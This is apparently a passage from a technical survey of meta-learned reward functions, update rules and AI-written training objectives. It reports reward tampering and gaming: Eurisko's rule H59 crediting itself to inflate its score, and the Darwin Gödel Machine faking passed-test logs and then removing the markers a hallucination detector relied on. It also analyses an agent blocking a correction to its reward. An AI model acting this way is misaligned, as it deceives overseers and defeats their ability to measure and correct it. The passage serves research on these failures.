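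That outer loop optimized the reward for its effect after only one update. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) extended this to an agent's whole *lifetime*, from random initial parameters to the end of training. The learned reward is a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. Its input is the agent's entire history, including states, actions, extrinsic rewards and the ends of episodes, and it outputs one number per step. The policy trains on that number alone, while the outer loop maximizes the total extrinsic reward over the lifetime. Each new agent starts with a fresh policy, so only the reward function carries what has been learned from one lifetime to the next.

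In one test, agents had to find an invisible goal that stayed in place for the 200 episodes of a lifetime but moved between lifetimes. A useful reward for this task encourages the agent to visit new places until it finds the goal, and then to keep returning to it. The researchers found that learned rewards could encode this kind of exploration and prepare agents for changes in their environment. The rewards still worked for other kinds of agent and when actions had new effects, whereas policies carried over directly from earlier agents did not adapt well. The researchers explain this by saying that a reward describes what to achieve, while a policy describes how to achieve it.

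This supports examining an objective instead of the policies trained on it. But a reward that depends on history is harder to examine than a game score. An agent may earn a high reward for its first visit to a room and a low one for its tenth, so a test that presented situations without their history could miss the change.

The computation still stopped the meta-gradient after a limited number of updates, so a second network estimated how much extrinsic reward the rest of the lifetime would bring. Without this estimate, the learned reward could not credit exploration whose benefits came many episodes later. The estimate only partly compensates for the short horizon, and it makes the learned objective depend on the accuracy of another learned model.

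### From toy environments to Atari

A learned reward leaves the rest of training to a standard algorithm, but researchers can replace that algorithm with a learned one too. Most reinforcement learning relies on *value functions*, which predict how much reward will follow from each situation. The agent improves these predictions by *bootstrapping*, or correcting the prediction for one situation with the prediction for the next. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether an outer loop could find such ideas without being given them, and called the result Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, uses a similar design on a much larger scale.

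| | Input | Output | What the outer loop maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned intrinsic reward (2020) | The agent's whole history | One reward per step | Total extrinsic reward over a lifetime |
| LPG (2020) | Rewards, episode endings, the discount on later rewards, the probability of each chosen action, and the agent's predictions | How much to raise or lower the probability of each chosen action, and targets for the predictions | The trained agent's return at the end of its lifetime |
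| DiscoRL (2025) | Rewards, episode endings, and the agent's policy and predictions | Target action probabilities, and targets for the predictions | The return of agents trained with the rule |

In LPG, the agent's prediction for each situation is a list of 30 numbers. Unusually, the researchers do not specify what these numbers mean, and they acquire a meaning only through the targets that the update rule sets for them. LPG also never receives the agent's observations, so the same rule can train an agent that reads a table of positions and one that processes screen images.

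Junhyuk Oh and colleagues trained LPG, a learned update rule, on 15 toy environments. Most were small grids with objects to collect, and the others were chains in which the first action decides a reward that arrives at the end. LPG beat A2C, a standard algorithm designed by people, on most of them. The researchers then used LPG, unchanged, to train agents on the far more complex Atari games. These agents exceeded human scores on 14 games, but LPG still did worse than A2C overall. Performance on Atari rose quickly as the researchers added toy environments, and the chains with delayed rewards helped most. The researchers warn that a rule learned this way may pick up unintended biases from its training environments.

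DiscoRL confirmed that more varied environments help. The first version of its learned update rule, Disco57, was discovered on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the study, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than any published rule designed by people. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, and researchers usually scale Atari scores so that 1 is human performance. Disco57 also beat published methods on ProcGen, which has randomly generated levels and was not used to discover the rule. It would have placed third in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game.

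For the second version, Disco103, the researchers added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks to the training environments. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark the study reported. It reached human-level performance in the survival game Crafter, which was not one of its training environments.

Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's AI chips, and discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. People still designed the agent's architecture, the measure of distance between outputs and targets, and some of the predictions, including one of future reward. The outer loop discovered a rule within this framework.

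The transfer results are good evidence that DiscoRL did not just memorize its training games. But in all these games a high score is what the designers wanted, so the results provide no evidence about what happens when the outer loop optimizes a flawed criterion. An outer loop that maximized the CoastRunners score, for example, would presumably find update rules that get boats circling the lagoon earlier in training.

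### Follow-up tests in 2026

Google DeepMind released Disco103 publicly, so other researchers can experiment on it. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined the rule's memory, a recurrent state that builds up over an agent's lifetime. In one experiment, agents played Catch, a simple paddle game, with every reward multiplied by a constant, which doesn't change what the designer wants. With its memory intact, Disco103 trained capable agents for multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, Disco103 worked only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

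The memory's contents also mattered. Luo gave one agent's memory to a new agent whose rewards were 0.001 times the normal size. If the first agent had trained on rewards 1,000 times the normal size, the new agent scored 0.53, where 1 is perfect play. It scored 0.02 if Luo also kept the borrowed memory from changing by restoring it after every update. With a memory from an agent trained on the same small rewards, the new agent scored about 0.9 either way. Inspecting only Disco103's fixed parameters is therefore not enough to know how it would train a particular agent, because that also depends on the memory, which changes during training. This dependence varies between tasks. In a small version of Breakout, resetting the memory did not narrow the range of reward sizes that worked.

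Another of Luo's experiments shows that a learned rule can seem more adaptable than one written by people because the two methods store different amounts of past experience. Luo reversed the effect of the controls partway through training on Catch. Disco103, which uses a learned rule, recovered much better than DQN, a widely used algorithm written by people. DQN trains on stored experience, and its store was still full of games played with the old controls. When Luo gave the two methods stores of equal size, DQN recovered slightly better. Its lead grew when Luo also emptied its store at the moment of the change.

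Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in a setting its discovery had not covered, where an agent learns alongside a partner that is also learning. In a navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07 during a short training run. Luo and Li then paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, and the score was 0.12 lower than when both were untrained. The apparent progress therefore came from the partner's learning or from the pair's adjustment to each other. Performance with an untrained partner is only one measure of skill, but an engineer who looked at the pair's score alone would have missed the decline.

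Here too, the better method depended on the length of training. Disco103 trailed MAPPO, a standard method for training teams of agents, in the shorter run, but overtook it when the researchers trained both for eight times as long. In a cooking game, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their own partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and collided with them less than half as often as MAPPO's agents did.

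*GREMLIN* repeated the discovery process with a far smaller budget and used randomly generated neural networks as the games. The resulting rule trained better agents than the same network did before discovery in all 26 games tested, including six designed by people, but it did worse than DQN in all six. In Acrobot, where an agent must swing a jointed arm upwards, the rule looked almost useless after 500,000 steps, but four of five agents had learned the task after 4 million. Disco103 beat DQN in only two of the six games. The agents in these tests were small and trained briefly, whereas those used to discover DiscoRL trained for 20 to 200 million steps. The result therefore doesn't contradict the *Nature* study, but it suggests that a learned rule's advantage depends on conditions similar to those in which it was discovered.

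### Meta-learned rewards for language models

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) applies similar ideas to chatbots. Its method, MeRLa, adds a learned term to the score from an ordinary reward model. The paper says this two-loop method improves training without changing which policy is best. When used with GRPO, a training method that compares answers within a group, MeRLa raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a popular chatbot benchmark from 84.3% to 90.8%.

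The algorithm in the paper doesn't match the description. MeRLa fits the extra term to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using the same loss as an ordinary reward model with two terms added to that loss. It trains no policy while it learns the extra term, so there is no inner loop and no meta-gradient through a policy's updates. An outer loop would instead train policies with the extra term and adjust the term according to how those policies turned out.

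The guarantee that the best policy stays the same also fails. It relies on additions that cancel over a full run. Let $\varphi(x, y_{\le t})$ be a number that the method assigns to the first $t$ words of an answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the additions for an answer of $T$ words sum to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\varphi(x, y_{\le t}) - \varphi(x, y_{<t})\right] = \varphi(x, y) - \varphi(x, \text{empty answer})$$

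The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it does not affect the best policy. But $\varphi(x, y)$ depends on the complete answer and can favor any answer over any other. The guarantee would hold if the method fixed $\varphi(x, y)$ at zero for all finished answers, but it does not. The paper calculates that the extra term could change the ranking of answers by at most 0.001. That figure measures how closely the term fits the form above. Since the form allows any preference between finished answers, a close fit does not limit how much the term can change the ranking.

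The simplest explanation for the reported gains is also that MeRLa is a second reward model. MeRLa gives each complete answer one extra number. If that number were the same for all answers to a prompt, it would cancel when GRPO compares them, and training would proceed exactly as before. A gain of 6.5 points is therefore possible only if MeRLa scores some answers higher than others. The gain may well be real, but the paper does not compare MeRLa with an ordinary second reward model trained on the same pairs and added with the same weight. It also tests only one language model.

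Agarwal and colleagues run both loops with language models, using a solver that writes code and an auditor that checks it. The outer loop picks the solver's and auditor's rewards from a fixed list, based on the results of earlier rounds. It doesn't have to differentiate through the long chain of updates, but it can only pick rewards that someone has put on the list.

Their analysis also shows why the best training rewards may have to keep changing. Suppose the auditor earns 1 for catching an error, loses 0.5 for flagging correct work and pays 0.1 for every check. If the solver is right with probability $p$, the average payoff of a check is

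$$(1 - p) \times 1 - p \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.9 - 1.5p$$

Once the solver is right more than 60% of the time, checking no longer earns the auditor enough reward to be worthwhile. Training then pushes the auditor to stop checking, which weakens the solver's incentive to avoid errors. An outer loop can respond by changing the rewards. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method produced 52% fewer coding hallucinations than the best alternative tested. On a separate coding benchmark, it produced 32% fewer than a fixed pass-or-fail reward.

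### Incentives that appear only in the outer loop

An outer loop can also favor behavior that the inner objective does not reward. For example, a news site might use a program to predict which stories people will click. Its accuracy can improve because it predicts better, or because its recommendations have made readers more predictable, perhaps by driving away those with varied tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a program's inputs that its own behavior causes. The incentive to cause this shift is *hidden* if the learner would not pick up the behavior even with unlimited training.

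In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step and therefore easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error one step later. If that variance is greater than about 0.25, the program lowers its total error by making a worse prediction now.

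Ordinary gradient descent does not exploit this opportunity, because it adjusts the prediction only to reduce the current error. The researchers added *population-based training*, an outer loop that runs several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. Learners that happen to predict more than 0.5 have lower errors later on, so the outer loop copies them. With this outer loop, learners often learned to make the worse prediction, even though the loss function hadn't changed.

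In a second test, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and received reward only for the present round. Defecting always gives more reward in the present round, but cooperating increases the reward available in the next. Agents trained with the outer loop sometimes learned to cooperate, and so did some agents trained without it using Q-learning, a standard algorithm. Designers can therefore fail to produce a short-sighted agent even when they reward it only for the present.

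The researchers also simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the user base changed more for the same accuracy. They built the simulation so that recommendations influence users. The results therefore show how an outer loop can amplify that influence, but not how large it is on real sites.

Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence on its environment benefits a different learner. It worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

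Reading the inner loss would not reveal this incentive, because the loss is the same with and without the outer loop. Selection alone is enough to create the incentive, so the trained program does not need a goal of its own, as it does in mesa-optimization. For example, a company would be running such an outer loop if it regularly replaced its chatbots with copies of those that kept users happiest over several months, even if each chatbot's training rewarded only the current reply.

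The experiments probably show a strong form of the effect, because population-based training copies a learner's parameters and so preserves its behavior. DiscoRL's outer loop passes on only the update rule, and each new agent starts from scratch. The loop could still favor rules that lead agents to change their own inputs, but such a rule would have to produce that behavior again in each agent.

### What analysis of learned rules has recovered

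Researchers have tried to work out what several of these rules do. A demanding test of an explanation is whether it can replace the learned network and produce the same behavior. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* comes closest to passing. The researchers restricted their search to a framework called Mirror Learning, in which every algorithm has the same structure except for a "drift" function that penalizes changes to the policy. The outer loop learned only this function, producing Learnt Policy Optimisation, and the researchers then replaced the function with a formula. The paper reports that both the learned version and the formula achieved state-of-the-art results on simulated robots and transferred to unfamiliar settings.

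The formula therefore accounts for most of what made the learned function useful, though the two may differ on some inputs. Another advantage of the restricted search is that whatever function the outer loop finds has theoretical guarantees, because, as *Discovered Policy Optimisation* notes, every method in the framework has them. These guarantees concern how well an agent learns to earn its reward and offer no protection if the reward is wrong.

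Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and Metz (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied learned optimizers, which are networks that decide how to change a model's parameters to reduce a given loss. They trained optimizers on four different tasks and found familiar techniques inside them, including momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of recent steps, and gradient clipping, which limits the effect of unusually large gradients. The optimizers also changed the learning rate over time and adapted it to conditions. They also traced how the networks' internal dynamics produce these behaviors. Their explanation applies to optimizers trained on single tasks, and those optimizers minimize a loss that people chose, which is a narrower job than DiscoRL's.

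Oh, Hessel and colleagues showed more about what LPG's predictions contain than about how the rule uses them. They trained a small network to recover the true value of each position in a grid world from the 30 numbers in LPG's prediction. It did almost as well as a standard method for learning values. It could also recover values for agents that care less about the future, which the standard method's single number could not provide. The outer loop had therefore produced a richer version of a familiar idea, the value estimate. The predictions also settled on nearly the same numbers from different random starting points, though no theorem guarantees this, and the researchers point out that such a rule could in principle cycle or diverge. They ran these tests in grid worlds, so the results do not explain why agents trained with LPG learned slowly in Breakout or ended up with a poor strategy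 in Yars' Revenge.

DiscoRL is less well explained. Kemaev and colleagues found that its predictions carry information about large rewards moderately far ahead and about how random the agent's future actions will be. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* also reports that the predictions draw on different parts of the screen from those the policy and the value function rely on. When the researchers altered the predictions for later moments, the targets for the present moment changed considerably, so the rule had developed a form of bootstrapping. This evidence is stronger than a correlation because it comes from an intervention. Nobody has fully explained what each prediction represents, and not enough is known to write a replacement for the network.

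Luo points out that the original study analyzed the predictions of Disco57, while most later work uses Disco103. A signal's effect may also depend on the setting. In team tasks, Luo and Li found that one group of Disco103's auxiliary predictions stayed close to purely random. These predictions seemed to contain almost no information, but they helped stop the policy from collapsing.

A formula like the one from *Discovered Policy Optimisation* may not exist for a rule as large as DiscoRL's. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding learning algorithms, including language models that propose readable code. They found that symbolic formulas scale poorly to rules that have a memory or take many inputs, and DiscoRL's rule does both. They recommend training a second network to imitate the learned one, which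 often improves performance with little extra computation, but someone still has to interpret the new network.

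## Training objectives written or changed by AI systems

Researchers can search over program code, which people can read, instead of learning a neural update rule such as DiscoRL's and then having to interpret it. A language model writes a reward function or a loss, an agent trains on it, and the language model reads the results and revises the code. This is still an outer loop around an inner one, but the language model proposes each change, so nobody has to calculate a meta-gradient.

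### Reward code from a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward programs for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward, and wrote 16 programs. The system trained a policy on each program and scored the policy with a fixed measure of success. GPT-4 then received the best program with a summary of its training run and wrote 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

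A success score alone can't show which part of a reward is failing, so each program also had to output the reward's separate terms, such as one for distance and one for speed. The summary listed how each term had changed during training. When the researchers left these details out, average scores on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, even though the training settings suited the experts' rewards. But Eureka chose its rewards using the same success measure that decided the comparison, and that measure can miss what people want. In a task where a humanoid robot had to learn to run, Eureka's best reward scored well because the measure gave no credit for a safe gait. The researchers then replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on the robot's gait, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new runner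 was slightly slower than the one trained on the original reward, but its gait was steadier and safer. A large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred the slower one.

### Evolved losses and update rules

Before language models could write such code, researchers evolved it through random changes. Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, represented a loss function as a graph of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger one. Their search altered these graphs at random, dropped those that failed on an easy task, and trained agents on several tasks with the rest. Starting from nothing, it rediscovered bootstrapping. Starting from the loss used by DQN, it found two losses that also worked well on Atari games, which had played no part in the search. One of them, DQNReg, is

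$$L = (Q - Y)^2 + 0.1\,Q$$

where $Q$ is the agent's prediction of future reward for the action it took. The target $Y$ is the reward it received plus its discounted prediction for the next situation. The first term is DQN's own loss. The second discourages high predictions, which is useful because DQN tends to predict too much reward.

The second term can also change which policy is best. The loss is lowest where its slope, $2(Q - Y) + 0.1$, is zero, which gives $Q = Y - 0.05$. For an agent that stores a separate prediction for every situation and action, this is the same as subtracting 0.05 from every reward. The subtraction is harmless in a game that gives 1 point for each step survived, but if the game gives 0.04, the reward for each step becomes $-0.01$ and the best policy is to end the game as soon as possible. The equivalence is less exact for neural networks, because their predictions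 share parameters. A reviewer could read this loss in seconds and miss the problem unless they did the calculation and knew how large the rewards were.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched over whole update rules. To encourage unfamiliar designs, they barred the language models from using several standard components, including bootstrapping. The model usually rewrote one complete component of an existing rule. Otherwise it combined two rules, and the search favored pairs that scored well and had dissimilar code. The researchers avoided small edits because these rarely helped and often destabilized training.

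Judging a new rule required training agents with it five times in each of five environments. One generation of candidates took about 30 hours on four GPUs. Scores were scaled from 0 to 1 between reference values for each environment. After ten generations, the best rules written by GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69, and those written by Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.37 to 0.47. A language model then proposed ranges for the numerical settings inside the best rules. With tuned settings, the rules were competitive with widely used algorithms.

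This search's outer criterion counts the best result an agent reaches at any point in training. This is a weakness because a rule whose agents peak early and then collapse can score as well as one whose agents stay at their peak. Overoptimization produces this kind of rise and fall, and the criterion does little to penalize it. Ma and colleagues likewise report the best of ten checkpoints from each training run.

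### Adjusting the objective during a run

*AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) lets a language model adjust the objective during a run, whereas the searches above keep the objective fixed while an agent trains on it. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4 receives measurements from the run, the current settings, and a history of its earlier changes and their results, and can either propose a change or leave everything as it is. A smaller model converts the proposal into a fixed format, and an ordinary program rejects any change that is outside the permitted range or moves a setting too far at once.

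The researchers tested this manager on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The arm's reward combined points for progress, a bonus for arriving safely and a penalty for collisions. They deliberately wrote two bad sets of training settings. The aggressive set changed the policy too fast and barely penalized collisions, and the cautious set had the opposite faults.

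| | Good settings | Aggressive, fixed | Aggressive, managed | Cautious, fixed | Cautious, managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 5 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 25–35 |
| Bonus for arriving safely | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 3–5 |
| Weight on progress | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Final rate of safe success | 0.695 | 0.121 | 0.764 | 0.413 | 0.705 |

The manager made both failing runs succeed without simply restoring the good settings. The three successful columns have very different rewards but similar results, partly because the manager also changed settings such as the learning rate. A reviewer therefore couldn't judge how careful the trained arm is from the reward weights alone. The manager couldn't improve the final figures by redefining success or collision, because those definitions were outside its control.

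In a second test, a small language model was overfitting, or memorizing its 2,000 training stories. The manager strengthened the settings that limit memorization and cut the weight on a side task from 0.1 to as little as 0.004. The final loss on new stories was 54.3% lower than without the manager. Rao and Advani note that stopping training early could also have helped. They tested only failures they had induced, with three runs per condition, and did not compare the manager with a simple rule written for each failure.

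The manager made 86 changes over six runs with the arm, or about 14 per run. Because the reward changed during training, a reviewer would need the whole sequence of versions to know what the arm learned from. The manager also did better when it could see its earlier changes. In one run without that history, it intervened at all 24 opportunities, often before the previous change could take effect, and the arm's final success rate was 0.656.

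### What a code review can catch

Reading reward code can reveal mistakes that would be hard to find in a neural network. Ma and colleagues print a reward program that Eureka generated for a robot hand that turns an object to a target position. One term, labeled as a penalty on rotation speed, applies only above a speed of 0.5. It subtracts 0.2 from the reward just above that speed, 0.016 at 1 and almost nothing at 1.5. The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, the opposite of what the label suggests. Another line caps a quantity at 1 although it can never exceed 1. A careful reader can find both oddities in a few minutes. If the reward were a neural network, someone would have had to think of testing the effect of speed to find the problem with the penalty.

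It is unclear from the code whether the reversed penalty matters, and it may even help if the hand does better by turning the object quickly. The search keeps any change that raises the score, including mistakes. Ma and colleagues also found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, especially on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated and still performed much better than the experts' rewards. The researchers see this as evidence that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design. The finding also means that reviewers can't judge a reward by how closely it resembles one they would have written.

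These systems can also produce more code than people can reasonably review. Eureka's settings allow up to 400 reward programs per task, or 11,600 for all 29 tasks. People can read the winners, but those show little of what the search tried and rejected. An update rule is also harder to review than a reward because it is a complete training procedure with interdependent parts. Sygkounas and colleagues point out that even small changes to an update rule can produce a different kind of learning. Reviewers can rule out some faults by reading the rule's code, but they have to train agents with it to learn most of its effects.

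### Eurisko's rule H59

Unlike the code under revision in the systems described so far, Eurisko's rules had access to the scores used to judge them. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored its concepts and rules of thumb as records, all of which it could edit. Each record had a "Worth" of up to 1,000, which rose or fell according to how useful the record had been. The program's successes included fleet designs that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, though Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win.

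One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team examined the rule but couldn't tell why it scored so high until they watched it run. Whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat, adds that the rule did nothing useful.

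Lenat found this kind of problem particularly difficult to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could change any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another faulty rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. No such protection was needed against it, because Eurisko happened to choose that rule as one of the first to delete.

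### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

In 2025, Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also edits its own code. This coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent rewrites the program but leaves the model's parameters fixed. The system scores each new version on programming tasks and stores it in an archive, and later versions can build on any archived version. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

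Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes wrote as if it had used its tools when it had not. In one case, it wrote a log showing that a set of software tests had passed, although it had never run them. Because the log became part of its input, the agent later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers then asked the system to reduce these false reports. To detect them, they had the surrounding program add special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. When the language model invented a tool's output, it tended to imitate the record, including the markers, so a marker in the model's own text indicated a false report.

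One version of the agent reduced the problem honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2 after two rounds of changes by removing the code that added the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool output, but the detector could no longer flag it. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent while it was editing itself. They saw this kind of gaming more often when they did not hide the code.

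Sakana AI says the researchers caught the change quickly because the system keeps a traceable record of every edit. But a reader of that record would still have needed to know what the markers were for. The new code saved the same information in a tidier format, and its comments described the edit as doing that, so it could have passed for routine maintenance. With H59, the first clue was an extremely high score, and watching the rule run revealed the cause. In both systems, the version that interfered with the measurement also had the best score, so selecting by score alone would have favored it.

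### The theory of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes why an agent might interfere with its own reward. Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward, either by altering the reward function or by corrupting the information it receives. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, circled for points without changing the rules.

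Let $\eta_t$ be the parameters of the reward function at time $t$, and $s_t$ the situation at that time. An ordinary agent that plans ahead from time $k$ tries to maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_{t \ge k} r_{\eta_t}(s_t)$$

which counts future rewards by whatever function is in force when they arrive. If the agent can change $\eta$, it has a reason to do so. The proposed remedy is for the agent to judge all future situations by its current function:

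$$\sum_{t \ge k} r_{\eta_k}(s_t)$$

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and earns 1 point for each parcel, which takes one step to deliver. It could also spend one step rewriting its reward so that standing still earns 100 points per step. An ordinary planner would rewrite the reward, because that earns 900 points and working earns only 10. A planner that scores future steps by its current reward counts only parcels. It could deliver at most nine after the rewrite but ten without it, so it keeps working.

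But the same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. Suppose the engineers plan to change the reward after step 5 so that it counts only undamaged parcels. The robot would then have to slow down and deliver one parcel every two steps. Under its current reward, accepting the change is worth 7.5 parcels on average, and using one step to block it is worth 9. A robot that correctly predicts its own later behavior will block the change. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that avoids this problem by planning as if it would keep following its current reward even after a change. It expects 10 parcels if it does nothing and 9 if it blocks the change, so it has no reason to interfere. The drawback is that it plans using a false prediction about its own behavior.

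Neither version helps if the current reward is already wrong, and neither would have stopped H59 or the removal of the markers. H59 falsified the records used to calculate Worth without changing the method of calculation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector also stayed the same, but the markers it relied on were removed. For corrupted information, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's whole history of observations, or on its beliefs about the true state of the world, because these are harder to distort than a single reading.

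The theory also assumes an agent that plans for reward. H59 was a simple rule, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests that Eurisko foresaw the gain when it created the rule. As in population-based training, an outer loop that selects by score can favor tampering without foresight. For such a loop, the closest equivalent of the remedy is to score each new version using a test and evidence that the version can't edit.

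### What Hyperagents may change

The original Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a fixed, handwritten step to decide what the agent should improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. Their system can change both the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes the changes, including their instructions, tools, memory, logging and number of calls to the language model. It can't change the evaluator, the task data, the language model itself or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also can't change the rule that selects which earlier versions to build on. The researchers ran all code in isolated containers and withheld a separate set of test tasks from the agents.

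Logging is on the editable list, and the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its markers by editing logging code. A fixed evaluator therefore protects the score only if the evaluator doesn't depend on records the agent writes. In the main Hyperagents experiments, the evaluator ran software tests, compared answers with human decisions or measured a simulated robot, all of which are harder for the agent to falsify. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the test tasks does not prevent an agent from gaming the training score.

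One task was to write reward code for a four-legged robot. The agents practiced by writing rewards for walking forward. They then had to write a reward that would get the robot's body as high as possible, without any trial runs. The median score over five runs of the whole process was 0.372, up from 0.060 for the initial agent. A reward for height alone scored 0.348. The evolved agents' rewards nearly always taught the robot to jump, whereas agents from an earlier method often wrote rewards that made it stand tall. Jumping is better by the evaluator's measure, but it would have failed if someone had wanted the robot to hold a camera up high, and the score would not have shown that failure.

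The system also developed some checks of its own. In another task, it had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. At one point it predicted acceptance for 99% of them and was right only 49% of the time. It had added code that flagged lopsided predictions, and after a correction its accuracy rose to 63%. This worked because the real decisions were available for comparison.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite the rule for selecting earlier versions. Starting from random selection, it reached an average score of 0.491 on paper review and robot rewards, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the researchers' handwritten rule. The differences were not statistically significant, so keeping this part under human control did not measurably reduce performance. The researchers say that fixed components make the experiments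 safer and more stable but limit self-improvement. They propose letting future versions modify the evaluation process as well.

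## Automatically chosen training tasks

The agents in *Hyperagents* could rewrite most of their own code but not the tasks they practiced on. Other systems keep the reward for each task fixed and let a program choose or write the tasks. The choice of tasks is part of the training objective, as in the earlier example of a cow detector trained only on grassy fields.

### Tasks as weights

Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns on task $i$, and $w_i$ the share of training that goes to that task. Training then pushes up the weighted sum

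$$J(\pi) = \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$$

People may have fixed every $V_i$, but the curriculum sets the weights. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the mazes. A policy that always finds the cheese averages 1 point, and one that always runs to the top left corner averages 0.99. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible score, it may produce either policy. Now suppose a curriculum keeps the same reward but raises the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere to one half. Running to the corner then averages only 0.5, so training is unlikely to stop at that policy.

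The weights would not matter to an ideal learner, because a policy that recognizes which maze it is in and does as well as possible in each one has the highest total under any weights. Real policies have limited capacity, and training stops early, so putting more weight on some tasks usually improves performance on them and worsens it elsewhere. A task with zero weight has no direct influence on training, although skills from other tasks may carry over to it. Most automated curricula also adjust the weights to the policy's current performance, so the objective keeps changing during training.

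### Regret and how to estimate it

Engineers often train agents in simulated worlds that a program can generate in endless variations, called levels. In *domain randomization*, the program draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, so each level's weight stays constant. A more ambitious curriculum uses an *adversary*, a program that looks for levels on which the policy does badly. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains that an adversary that simply minimizes the policy's score often produces levels that no agent could solve.

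An adversary that maximizes regret avoids this. The regret of policy $\pi$ on level $i$ is

$$G_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi)$$

or the best achievable return minus the policy's own. If a wall closes off the cheese, the best achievable return is 0, so the regret is 0. In a maze that the policy has mastered, both returns are 1 and the regret is again 0. If the mouse could reach the cheese but runs to an empty corner, the regret is 1, and the adversary keeps selecting such mazes until the policy improves on them. Once neither side can improve any further, the policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, which theorists call *minimax regret*.

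Nobody knows the best achievable return on most levels, so regret has to be estimated. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) points to one solution, PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. PAIRED uses a second agent's return as the estimate of the best achievable return. If the second agent earns 1 in a maze where the first earns 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.8. The estimate can be no better than the second agent, though. If both agents fail in a maze that a better agent could solve, the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for choosing that maze.

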